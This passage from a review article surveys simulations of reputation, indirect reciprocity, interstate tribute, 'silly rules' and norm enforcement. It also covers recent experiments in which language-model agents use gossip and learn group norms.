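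All of this assumes that everyone agrees on each person's reputation. In Ohtsuki and Iwasa's model, one observer watches each encounter and tells the whole population, so if the observer makes a mistake, everyone believes it.

### How one error spreads

Hilbe and colleagues drop that assumption and give each agent a private list of who is good and who is bad. In the main simulations, a bystander has a 90% chance of seeing any given encounter, and anyone who learns of the donor's act has a 5% chance of misreading it, independently of the others.

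Suppose that all agents use stern judging and start out thinking well of one another.

1. Ann helps Bob, but Carl misreads this as a refusal. Carl alone now thinks Ann is bad.
2. Carl is drawn as donor to Ann and refuses her. He thinks this was justified, but the others saw him refuse a good player, so they now think Carl is bad.
3. Dana refuses Carl. The others approve. Carl, who still thinks of himself as good, decides that Dana is bad.
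4. Eve helps Ann. The others approve again, but Carl sees someone helping a bad player and decides that Eve is bad too.

One misreading has put the reputations of four agents in dispute, although everyone applied the same rule and saw the last three acts correctly.

A short calculation shows where this leads. Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about the recipient will also disagree about the donor, unless exactly one of them misreads the act. Let *d* be the chance that two observers disagree about a random agent, and *m* the chance that exactly one of them misreads an act they both see. After they next judge everyone, their chance of disagreement is

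$$d' = d(1-m) + (1-d)m$$

With a 5% error rate, the chance that exactly one of two observers errs (*m*) is 9.5%. If the observers start in full agreement, their rate of disagreement (*d*) rises to 9.5% after one round of judgements, 33% after five and 44% after ten. For any error rate above zero, it settles only at 50%, the level expected if both observers judged at random. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, stern judges also end up assigning reputations at random.

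Image scoring judges only the act, so disagreement doesn't spread from one agent to the next and stays at 9.5%. Taking the recipient's reputation into account allows observers to excuse a justified refusal, but it also spreads their disagreement about the recipient to the donor. Simple standing falls in between because help always earns a good reputation, so a dispute about the recipient matters only when the donor refuses.

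### Which of the eight rules fail

Hilbe and colleagues then let each rule compete against unconditional helpers and unconditional defectors in a population of 50 agents, which copy one another using the same kind of imitation formula as before. The table lists the verdicts on which the eight rules differ and how often agents used each rule in the long run.

| Rule | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | Share of the time |
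|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Good | Good | Bad | 30.0% |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad | 89.1% |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | 0.1% |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good | 0.0% |
| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad | 24.4% |
| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | 50.0%, with no cooperation |

L3 to L6 fail because a defector can earn a good reputation by refusing another defector. In a population split equally among rule-followers, helpers and defectors, the rule-followers judged 31% to 50% of the defectors to be good. The more defectors there are, the more often they meet and earn good reputations by refusing each other. A few newcomers using one of these rules would therefore waste their help on defectors and never get established.

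L8's followers end up thinking that everyone is bad and never help anyone. Because they behave exactly like defectors, the two groups split the time equally, which gives L8 its respectable-looking 50%.

Under the rules L1 and L7, populations cycle between judging, unconditional helping and defection. A good donor can help anybody without losing her good reputation, but may well lose it if she refuses someone because of a misreading. Unconditional helpers therefore do well and spread, defectors then exploit them, and eventually players who follow the judging rule return. Defectors prevail 66% of the time with L1 and 70% with L7. A single unconditional helper has a 9.7% chance of taking over a population of L1 players. The chance is only 0.2% under consistent standing, because a good donor who helps a bad recipient loses her good reputation under that rule.

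Consistent standing is the only rule that competes successfully with other strategies, and even then average cooperation rarely exceeds 65%. In a population where everyone uses it and sees every encounter, cooperation falls below 70% once the error rate passes 5%. A single disagreement always gets resolved eventually, but so slowly that new errors accumulate in the meantime. Defectors can invade if the benefit of helping (*b*) is too small relative to its cost (*c*), and unconditional helpers can invade if it is too large. Simulations suggest that a mutant rule differing in one entry may also invade.

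Most of the early evidence on private opinions came from simulations like these. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) uses mathematical analysis instead, and still calls the survival of cooperation under noisy, private assessment a major open problem. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) analyses the eight rules mathematically and traces both the level of cooperation and its stability to a few of their features.

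### Repairing the agreement

The most direct remedy is a shared institution that announces one verdict on each agent. It can still misjudge an agent, but everyone then holds the same opinion of her, and she regains her good reputation the next time she helps a good recipient. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) points out that Ohtsuki and Iwasa had in effect assumed such a central authority. Like the punishment fund, though, this institution gives agents a reason to bribe whoever runs it.

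Gossip might help agents agree on reputations without an official body to decide them. The agents in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations never talk to one another, but the researchers suggest that rules which fail under private information may sustain full cooperation when agents share and discuss what they know. Some evidence from people supports this. Hilbe and colleagues cite an experiment in which gossip changed and aligned participants' beliefs even though all had witnessed the same events, and *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes participants acting on third-party reports even when those were noisy. However, people may correct for a bad source in ways that simple agents cannot.

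Tolerance mostly fails to improve cooperation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* distinguishes generous judgement, which means sometimes judging a bad player to be good, from generous action, which means sometimes helping a player one still thinks is bad. Generous judgement tends to add noise and let defectors invade, probably because observers who forgive at random don't all forgive the same people. Generous action helps a few of the rules slightly but doesn't bring full cooperation.

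Graded judgements handle unreliable information better than a simple label of good or bad. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) replaces the label with a numerical score, and agents help anyone whose score is above a threshold. A single misreading lowers the score by one step, which is seldom enough to drop a respected agent below the threshold, so later observations can correct it. With scores, four of the leading eight norms become robust to private, unreliable information.

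Information can also be missing rather than wrong. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) studies populations in which observers see only some of the donors' acts.

### Order at a collective cost

Judging agents on one type of behaviour and rewarding them in another can also stop disagreements from causing further disagreements. In Salahshour's (2022) *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms*, agents play two games. Their choices in the first, a Prisoner's Dilemma, give them a reputation as a cooperator or a defector. In the second, they meet a new partner, learn that partner's reputation (sometimes wrongly), and choose whether to insist or yield. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both yield, they get 3 each, and if both insist, they get nothing. Nobody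 judges conduct in the second game, so insisting there cannot damage anyone's reputation.

The norm that evolves is that cooperators insist when they meet defectors, and defectors yield. Suppose cooperating in the first game costs 1. A cooperator who meets a yielding defector gets 5 and is left with 4. Had it defected instead, the other would have insisted and it could have got 1 at best. The cooperative equilibrium exists as long as

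$$c < T_B - S_B$$

where $T_B$ is what an agent gets by insisting when the other yields (5) and $S_B$ is what the one who yields gets (1). Any cost below 4 will do.

The benefit of cooperation, *b*, doesn't appear in this condition. If *b* is zero, every act of "cooperation" destroys a point and helps nobody. Agents still keep cooperating, because having done so settles who yields and avoids the collision in which both get nothing. Salahshour concludes that moral norms can be just as effective at promoting order when the behavior they require is purely a loss to the group. A norm's survival in a simulation therefore isn't evidence that the society is better off for having that particular norm.

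When agents interact only with their neighbours, errors about reputation can even help the norm evolve, though a high error rate may still make cooperators lose more than they gain. The result depends on the second game. When both players do best by matching each other instead, cooperation requires favourable starting conditions, and it did not evolve at all in the simulations with neighbours.

### Reputation among language models

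Language models can judge one another without a table of verdicts because they can read and write opinions in plain language. Reputation also works without anyone to enforce an agreement, unlike the contracts in a later case.

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) simulate 20 agents, some prosocial and some self-interested, all running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent privately records a sentence about each partner, such as a complaint about selfishness, and a score from −1 to 1. It updates both after every encounter, and it can pass on gossip and cut ties with agents it distrusts. The table gives cooperation rates over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

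| What agents can use | Prisoner's Dilemma | Voluntary energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip adds only two to four percentage points once agents keep records. In the energy-saving scenario, about 90% of gossip was praise, so listeners seldom heard warnings. Without records, gossip does somewhat better than nothing, but the results vary a lot between runs.

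Cooperation held even though the agents kept private records, which Hilbe and colleagues would expect to cause trouble. However, the program never makes an agent misread its partner's action. The agents also use graded scores, which resemble Schmid and colleagues' remedy. They can meet the same partner again or drop a bad one, and donors in the standard model can't plan on doing either. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these advantages, so it is weak evidence that language models can handle noisy opinions.

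*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) stays much closer to the theory. Nine agents play the donation game with *c* = 1 and *b* = 5 for 36 rounds, just enough for every pair to meet once, so nobody can repay a partner directly. The instructions describe each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and contain no request to cooperate. After each round, the recipient posts a message about the donor to a public log, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism.

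Agents alternate between donating and receiving, and value each later round at a fraction γ of the one before. If everyone helps agents with a clean record, an agent who keeps helping can expect

$$-c + \gamma b - \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{\gamma b - c}{1-\gamma^2}$$

while one who refuses gets nothing from then on. Helping is therefore worthwhile if γ is at least *c*/*b*, or 0.2 here, and Zhu and colleagues set it at 0.99. If the agents know which round is the last, refusing is the best choice in that round, and so in the one before it, all the way back to the start. Even in an endless game, universal refusal remains an equilibrium, so gossip makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

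| Model | Endless game, no gossip | Endless game, gossip | Known last round, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |

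(The "endless" games also stop after 36 rounds, but the agents don't know that.)

The models in the first four rows, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, follow the incentives closely. GPT-4o mini helps 96% of the time even when the theory predicts no help, so Ren and colleagues' results with the same model call for caution. Each average comes from just five runs, and the standard errors for Qwen3 and Gemini are above 20 percentage points. In a second game, where both partners decide at once, LLaMA 4 Maverick's cooperation with gossip was only 17%.

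The public log removes most of the pressure that Hilbe and colleagues applied, because every agent reads the same report. The log works much like Ohtsuki and Iwasa's single observer, except that the reporter has a stake. When a donor rightly refuses to help a defector, the defector writes the only public account of the refusal, and readers who ignore the context will blame the donor, just as they would under image scoring. The equilibrium also gives reporters no positive reason to be honest, since a report doesn't affect its writer's payoff.

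Zhu and colleagues tested two kinds of hostile newcomer. The first always refused to help and posted nothing, and the other agents helped it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated. The second, a harder test, was a pair of colluders who never helped, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the colluders, partly because they checked the reports against their own experience.

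Disagreement returned when Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. Cooperation dropped sharply if the agents had no shared convention for what the digits meant, even though they could all see the same signals. Even after the researchers told the agents that 1 was positive and 0 negative, several models cooperated less than they had with full sentences.

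## Rules of conduct and the balance of power between simulated states

An agent with a bad reputation can lose the help of others, but this matters less if it is strong enough to take what it wants. States face this problem because no court or police force has authority over them. In simulations of interstate systems, the agents are states, the pressure comes from unequal power, and the main test is whether many states remain independent or one comes to dominate the rest.

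*The management of power in a warring state system* uses a large computer simulation to compare three foreign policies: balancing, collective security and laissez-faire. Under balancing, states join forces against whichever state is becoming too strong. Under collective security, all states defend the victim of any attack. Under laissez-faire, each state looks after its own interests.

Balancing and collective security often call for the same action. If the strongest state attacks a weak one, both policies favor helping the weak state. But if a weak state attacks the strongest, collective security requires the other states to defend the strongest, while balancing gives them a reason to let it lose some power.

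In the study of international relations, Realists traditionally recommend balancing and Idealists recommend collective security. The simulation tested their advice against two goals, preserving the system and keeping individual states alive. These goals can conflict, since a system can remain divided among several great powers after they have absorbed all the small states. The results tended to favour the Idealist position on both goals, which is somewhat surprising because balancing aims directly to stop any one state from dominating.

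### Axelrod's tribute model

A later model shows in more detail how power builds up when states follow neither policy. *A Model of the Emergence of New Political Actors* (Axelrod, 1995) places ten states in a circle, so each has two neighbours. Each state starts with 300 to 500 units of wealth, which also serves as military strength, and gains 20 units a year.

Every year, the program gives three randomly chosen states the chance to demand tribute from another state. The target can either fight or pay 250 units, or everything it has if it has less. In a fight, each side loses an amount equal to a quarter of the other side's wealth. If a state with 400 units fights one with 300, the first ends with 325 and the second with 200. The fight destroys a quarter of their combined wealth and widens the gap between them from 100 to 125.

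In Axelrod's tribute model, war never changes borders. Axelrod contrasts this with Stoll and Cusack's simulation in *Exploring Realpolitik* (1990), where states grow mainly by conquering territory. No state can disappear from the tribute model, so it can show one state dominating the others but not the system collapsing into a single state.

A target without allies fights only if fighting would cost it less than paying. This means that it pays in two cases:

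- the demander has at least 1,000 units, so that a fight would cost the target 250 or more
- the target has no more than a quarter of the demander's wealth, so that a fight would take everything it has

Neither holds at the start, when the richest possible state has 500 units and the poorest 300. The first demands therefore lead to fights, and the demander loses wealth too. In Axelrod's example, a state with 500 units makes a demand on a neighbour with 400. The neighbour fights because losing 125 is better than paying 250, and the demander loses 100 and gains nothing.

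But repeated fights can turn a small advantage into control. If the states with 400 and 300 units fight three times in a row, they end with about 245 and 50, ignoring yearly income. The weaker state now has less than a quarter of the stronger one's wealth, so it pays instead of fighting.

Growth also makes extortion easier, because the tribute stays at 250 while the damage from a war rises with the attacker's wealth. A state with 10,000 units can collect tribute from a lone neighbour with 9,000, because the neighbour would lose 2,500 by fighting. Wars can therefore become less frequent because states are easier to extort, rather than because they are more restrained.

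### Why states might leave resistance to others

Allies change these calculations. Suppose a state with 1,200 units makes a demand on a neighbour with 400, and two other states with 400 each could help the neighbour. Allies on the same side share the damage in proportion to the wealth they contribute.

| Who resists | What happens |
|---|---|
| The target alone | It pays 250, because fighting would cost 300. The demander grows to 1,450 |
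| The target and one helper | They fight and lose 150 each. The demander falls to 1,000 |
| The target and both helpers | The demander makes no demand, because the defenders are as strong as it is |

A single helper loses 150 units to save the target 100, so that year the two together are worse off than if the helper had stayed out. But the demander ends with 1,000 units instead of 1,450, which makes every other state safer, including those that did nothing. Each state would therefore prefer that another do the resisting. Peer-punishers face the same dilemma when others leave the punishing to them.

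If both helpers commit to defending the victim and the demander knows it, they lose nothing. A state that promises to defend any victim risks heavy losses only if too few others make the same promise. This is one reason collective security might outperform balancing, in which states may wait to see who else will act. A pact could still fail, because if one helper withdraws, the other has to fight to keep its promise.

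States in the tribute model take sides out of loyalty, which Axelrod calls commitment, and never make this calculation. Commitment starts at zero between every pair of states and can rise to 100%. Two states become 10 percentage points more committed to each other whenever one pays the other tribute or they fight on the same side, and 10 points less committed whenever they fight on opposite sides. When a war breaks out next to a state, the state joins the side to which it is more committed and contributes a percentage of its wealth equal to that commitment. If it is equally committed to both, it stays neutral.

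Paying tribute turns a victim into an ally of the state that extorted it, which is nearly the opposite of balancing. In the first simulation, state 5 fought its neighbour, state 4, in year 9 and collected tribute from it in year 10. In year 11, state 4's support allowed state 5 to demand tribute from state 3, on the far side of state 4, and state 3 paid. By year 14, states 3 and 4 were both helping state 5 fight state 2.

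### Blocs, and the wars between them

These loyalties usually sorted the ten states into two blocs. In the second simulation, states had only weak ties to their neighbours in year 25. By year 50 they had formed two blocs with no commitments between them, because each war strengthened ties within an alliance and weakened ties between opposing sides.

A bloc typically has one strong state that lives off tribute from the others. It targets whichever state is most lucrative at the time, so its demands rotate among the members and keep them from growing strong. Occasionally a member escapes these demands long enough to collect tribute of its own and becomes too strong for the leader to challenge profitably. In the five main simulations, no bloc member ever fought its leader, even though the rules allowed several members to attack it together.

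Axelrod regards these blocs as new political actors because they control their members and act together towards outsiders, and other states treat them as a unit. One advantage he sees is that a larger actor might stop its members from overusing a commons, although he notes that the Soviet Union had the power to control pollution from its factories and chose not to.

A bloc's leader can usually prevent a fight between two members by taking a side. But if it is fully committed to both, it stays neutral and the fight goes ahead. Collective security would instead require it to defend whichever member was attacked.

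Commitments to other states can also ruin a strong state. In year 911 of the first simulation, state 10 made a demand on state 9, and the war that followed drew in every state. State 5, the richest, was 10% committed to state 9 and had no commitment to state 10, so it contributed 10% of its wealth to state 9's side. When the two sides fought again that year, it contributed 20%. Five more such wars followed between 915 and 918, and contributions rose as commitments grew. The fighting destroyed over three-quarters of the wealth in the system. Axelrod compares state 5's decline to "imperial overstretch", the historian Paul Kennedy's term for the excessive commitments of great powers.

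The weak states that start or accept these wars bear little of the damage. Suppose that a state with 300 units belongs to a defending alliance worth 6,000, and that attackers worth 8,000 demand a tribute of 250 from it. A war would do 2,000 units of damage to the defenders, but the target would bear only 100 of it. The target therefore fights rather than pay the tribute, and its protectors lose the other 1,900. A collective-security pact that shared damage in this way would have the same weakness whenever it failed to deter an attack, because the state that decides whether to fight would not bear most of the damage.

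The same rules can also produce a long peace. In the second simulation, there were no fights after year 200, and total wealth grew steadily. The five simulations differed only in the states' initial wealth and in which states got the chance to make demands, so five is too few to tell how common either outcome is. Each simulation took 23 seconds on a Macintosh of the time, so a thousand would have taken about six and a half hours, though Axelrod points out that analysing the results could take days or weeks.

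A state could count as successful and still end up with less than it would have had without extortion. Axelrod counts a state as successful if it has more than 10,000 units after 1,000 years, and 14 of the 50 states did. But if no state had ever made a demand, each would have ended with at least 20,300 units from its yearly income alone. The other 36 states therefore finished with less than half of what they would have had if every state had kept a rule against extortion.

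### Starting power, reach and the cost of war

Half of the 14 successful states started with below-average wealth. A rich state can make more demands early on, but it is also a more attractive target and may start fights it would do better to avoid. However, this result covers only mild inequality. The richest state can start with at most five-thirds of the poorest one's wealth, far short of the four-to-one advantage that would let it collect tribute immediately.

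Alliances seem to matter more than a small head start in wealth. Axelrod ran further simulations in which he changed one feature at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Two neighbours start with a 10% commitment to each other | They become fully committed, and both tend to prosper |
| One state neither gives nor receives commitment | It does very poorly |
| Every state can reach every other, as with sea power | A single powerful state tends to dominate |
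| States ignore wealth when making demands, and targets always fight | Two blocs form, and one gets virtually all the wealth |
| Simulations last up to 10,000 years | Large wars recur, and strong states keep rising and falling |

The effect of reach suggests that distance protected the balance of power. On the circle, a state can threaten a distant target only if every state in between joins it. With sea power, the strongest state can choose the most profitable target anywhere in the system, and each payment it receives makes its next demand harder to refuse.

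When states ignore wealth and always fight, no state can avoid a losing war by paying, and one bloc takes almost everything. The ordinary rules aren't very peaceful, but they prevent that outcome by letting weak states limit their losses and keeping strong states from making demands on even stronger ones.

Restraint can also benefit the state that practises it. Axelrod tested a more cautious rule, under which a state makes no demand if the target would lose less by fighting than by paying. A lone state using this rule did much better than the others. When every state used it, a lone state that went back to the old rule did worse, so the cautious rule can spread and then persist.

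*Fortune Favours the Bold* finds that overconfidence prevails among simulated states that compete on a grid and differ in how confident they are of their own strength. The simulations covered all 162 combinations of three grid sizes, two kinds of border, three initial numbers of states (10, 50 or 100), three levels of how decisive conflicts are, and three spreads of initial confidence, with 50 runs of each. In every setting, the median state at the end was overconfident, and in most cases only one state was left.

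That result holds as long as the cost of war is relatively low, which may explain the difference between the two models. In the tribute model, the winner of a war gains nothing directly and loses wealth equal to a quarter of the other side's, so a state that provokes needless fights falls behind. Where war costs little, a state that avoids it may leave the gains to bolder rivals. A norm of restraint would then depend on other states making aggression costly, as balancing and collective security are both meant to do.

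## Rules that forbid harmless things

Most rules in the earlier cases forbid acts that hurt others, such as free-riding or extortion. Human societies also enforce many rules against harmless acts, especially rules about dress, food and manners. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls these "silly rules". A rule is silly in this sense if following it gives nobody else a direct material benefit, however much it means to the people who follow it.

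One example is the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, but on nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine. They use only dark feathers, and they mock the one man who prefers bright ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules, which forbid harmless things, can make a group sturdier even though enforcing them takes effort. Members can tell from them whether anyone is still enforcing the rules that matter. The paper calls this property legibility.

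### Evidence about enforcement

In one model, some members of a group are punishers, who always punish a violation, and the others never do. Nobody knows the proportion of punishers. In each period, a member can leave and get nothing from then on, or stay and meet another member. One of the two becomes the potential victim of an outsider, and the other is the bystander. The outsider breaks the rule only if the bystander is not a punisher.

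Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the outsider complies and loses 1 if not, while under a silly rule the victim's payoff is zero either way. Under both kinds of rule, members find out whether their partner is a punisher, because punishers give up a small part of their payoff to signal it.

Leaving the fee aside, membership is worthwhile if more than half of the members are punishers. Each member estimates that share as

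$$p = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

where α goes up by 1 whenever it meets a punisher and β whenever it meets a non-punisher. The starting values express what the member believed beforehand, and how firmly.

Suppose that 60% of members are punishers. In a long-settled group, α might be 30 and β 20, which gives an estimate of 60%. Meeting one non-punisher lowers it only to 30/51, or 59%. If something shakes the members' confidence so that α falls to 1.2 and β to 0.8, the estimate is still 60%, but meeting one non-punisher lowers it to 1.2/3, or 40%. A member that considered only its next meeting would then leave. Four in ten members will meet a non-punisher at their first meeting, even though enforcement has not weakened.

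Silly rules add meetings in which the victim has nothing to lose, without reducing the number of important ones. If 90% of meetings fall under silly rules, a member observes ten partners in the time it would otherwise take to observe one. If six of the ten are punishers, the member's estimate of the share of punishers is 7.2/12, again 60%. The chance that the estimate is below half falls from 40% to about 17%.

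Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each setting:

| Situation | Actual share of punishers | Starting α and β | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled group | 60% | 30 and 20 | Groups shrink and collapse more often |
| Confidence drops without good reason | 60% | 1.2 and 0.8 | Groups last longer, if signalling is cheap |
| Enforcement really has dropped | 40% | 1.2 and 0.8 | Groups collapse sooner, if signalling is cheap |

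After the unfounded loss of confidence, about 75% of the groups with 90% silly rules still existed after 250 timesteps, each long enough for one important meeting per member. These surviving groups had an average of 50 members. The groups with fewer silly rules that survived lost most of their members first.

The last row counts as a success in this model, because members of a group with 40% punishers lose points on average and are better off leaving. Silly rules make the decision to stay depend more on the real level of enforcement and less on a few unlucky meetings, so they don't hold a group together when enforcement is too weak for members to benefit.

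The fee limits how many silly rules a group can sustain, because punishers lose points to it at every meeting. If 90% of the rules are silly, a punisher incurs ten fees for each important meeting, or 0.2 points at a fee of 0.02. When 60% of members are punishers, an important meeting brings the victim 0.2 points on average. Each member is the victim only half the time, so the meeting is worth just 0.1 and the punisher loses by staying. Without silly rules, the punisher would lose only 0.02 to the fee for the same 0.1. Simulations of settled groups show this pattern. At a fee of 0.02, groups with many silly rules collapsed rapidly while those with the fewest kept their size, and groups with more silly rules began to survive as the fee was lowered.

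In this model, silly rules help members judge how much enforcement there is. Punishers never stop punishing, so second-order free-riders cannot appear, and the model cannot test whether silly rules also keep enforcement going.

### Practice in enforcement

A second experiment used reinforcement-learning agents, which have to learn how to punish. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) placed eight agents at a time in a small world with plenty of berries in 24 colours, each worth 4 points. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps. From then on, every berry the agent eats is worth 1 point. By that time the agent has eaten many other berries, so it can hardly work out which one poisoned it.

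Agents can also fire a beam, which takes 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. An agent that eats a taboo berry is marked by a change of colour that only the other agents can see. Hitting a marked agent earns the punisher 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and removes the mark. A taboo berry is therefore not worth eating once the chance of being hit exceeds 4/35, or about 11%, even if there is no other berry nearby.

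The populations differed only in which berries were taboo:

| Condition | Taboo berries | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | They never learned to avoid the poison |
| Important rule | The poisonous one | They learned to avoid it, and eventually earned more than agents without rules |
| Silly rule | The poisonous one and a harmless one | They avoided the poison sooner and more reliably, and earned the most in the middle of training |

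Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations under each of the two sets of rules and divided training into ten stages. The silly rule significantly raised total reward in the fourth, fifth and sixth stages, and the increases in the fourth and fifth remained significant after a correction for ten comparisons. Late in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one.

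The order in which the agents learned explains the advantage. They first stopped hitting unmarked agents, since those hits only lost them points. Then they got better at hitting marked agents, and they learned to avoid taboo berries only after punishment had become reliable. A second taboo produces more offenders early on, which gives agents more practice at chasing and hitting them. Agents can use that skill on any offender, but they have to learn to avoid each colour of taboo berry separately.

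To check this, Köster and colleagues took agents out of their populations and put each in an empty room with a single object. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. Populations whose agents punished more readily early in training tended to avoid the poison better later. This correlation was strong with one taboo (−0.86) but weaker with two (−0.46), where it could be due to chance.

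The comparison doesn't show that harmlessness itself helps, because no population had a taboo on a second poisonous berry. Such a taboo should give the agents just as much practice, although a taboo on a harmless berry lets them practice without anyone being poisoned.

*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines the related question of whether people who watch others punish some violations learn enforcement rules that they then apply to new ones. As the title indicates, people do adapt how they punish, though here by watching rather than by practising.

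Evidence that others will punish should help after a shock, when members know how to punish but are unsure whether others still will. It should help little in a settled group. Practice at punishing should help while agents are still clumsy and matter less as they become skilled, which fits the fading advantage in the berry world. A society whose members were still skilled at punishing but had lost confidence in each other would benefit only from the evidence.

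### Cost, wrongful punishment and bad rules

The most obvious objection to these rules is that punishing harmless acts is wasteful. Even a correct punishment in the berry world lowers the group's total by 20 points, and by the end of training, groups with the silly rule no longer earned a higher total reward. Köster and colleagues reply that the benefits can outweigh these losses when the important rule is hard to learn. An earlier version of their paper, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), partly supports this. The advantage of the silly rule tended to be larger with more kinds of berry, a longer delay before the poison acted, or more agents, but it did not rise steadily with any of them.

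More punishment can also mean more mistakes. Hitting an unmarked agent loses the group 55 points, and populations with two taboos made this mistake more often at first. Later they made it less often than populations with one taboo, some of which relapsed into hitting agents indiscriminately. No population with two taboos relapsed in this way. This answers the concern about punishing the wrong agent, but an agent that eats the harmless berry still loses 35 points for something that hurt nobody. The group's total reward doesn't show which agents lost points to train the group.

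The hardest objection is that a population skilled at punishing whatever carries a mark will enforce a harmful rule just as efficiently, much as the norm in Salahshour's model survived when keeping it benefited nobody. The faster collapse that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report only partly answers this objection. In their model, members leave when too few others enforce the important rules, which are assumed to be good.

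Machines that learn norms could make this worse. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots trained on older texts, such as children's stories from ten or twenty years ago, may keep outdated norms alive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already raised a similar possibility: if robots enforce silly rules, the rules may become harder to change and lose some of their value as signals.

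Both experiments also assume a willingness to punish. In the berry world, it comes from the 15 points agents earn for each correct hit, and Köster and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that punishment would evolve without such a reward. In Axelrod's metanorms game, vengefulness decayed when there was nobody to punish. A steady supply of trivial offences might prevent that, but neither experiment could test this because neither lets the motive for punishing decay.

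### Language models as newcomers

By 2026, researchers were treating the value of silly rules as more or less established. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) describes such rules as essential to the stability of a normative system, but it cites earlier work for this and does not test it. Its experiment, like a similar one in *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a language model can learn a silly rule from the way a group enforces it. Gillian Hadfield, who worked on both older papers, is an author of both new ones.

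In the experiment by Wynn and colleagues, a newcomer joins a group of language models that discuss exam questions. The group follows a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble", and gives the newcomer no help unless it follows the rule too. Newcomers that had only a record of past discussions mostly failed to learn the rule. They did better with an added component that edits their messages to match the group's norms, although success still varied widely with the rule and the model.

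The group's members then acquired personal quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these quirks along with the rule, and many copied the quirks more often than they followed the rule. They didn't become more selective when copying interfered with the task. When answers were limited to 200 words and the quirks were ones such as opening with a sonnet, accuracy and rule-following both dropped steeply for nearly all the models. Children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside.

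Li and colleagues put a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar place for 200 steps, among scripted agents that follow a hidden rule, such as one about which door to use or what shape a queue should take. A red X appears on anyone who breaks the rule. Afterwards, the newcomer has to complete errands without breaking it once.

| Newcomer | Errands completed with no violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
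| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% |
| Best human attempt at each rule (25 of the 50 rules) | 88.0% |

The models had little trouble following a rule once they knew it, but they struggled to learn rules from other agents. Their beliefs about the rule improved most after their own violations, less after they saw others punished, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. Other agents made 173 moves that contradicted this belief without penalty, but the model changed its mind only after its own next penalty.

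In the evidence mechanism, members learn about enforcement from every meeting, including those where they have nothing at stake. A language model that learns mainly from its own penalties would learn less from the same silly rules. The evidence for this is indirect, though, because members in the 2018 model already know the rules and estimate only how many others enforce them.

Unselective copying could also weaken the signal, because if newcomers imitate quirks that nobody enforces, a shared habit is no longer evidence that anyone is prepared to punish. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what would happen if many artificial agents, such as self-driving cars, joined a human group and ignored its silly rules. They suspected that the effect might be the same as having fewer silly rules, because people would have fewer chances to see whether bystanders enforce anything.

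## Populations built to follow different moral codes

A moral code can also be a disposition inside an agent, which then follows the code even when nobody would punish it or refuse to help it for doing otherwise. The code can be unconditional, such as "always cooperate", or conditional, such as "cooperate with those who cooperate". Researchers have built both kinds into learning agents and language models and placed these among selfish agents.

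An unconditional code can benefit a group while leaving its followers worse off than the other members. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each. If only one player defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. As in the public goods game, each additional cooperator makes the population richer, but defectors always earn more than cooperators. The difference here averages 1 point if agents meet at random, so the code disappears if agents copy whoever earns more.

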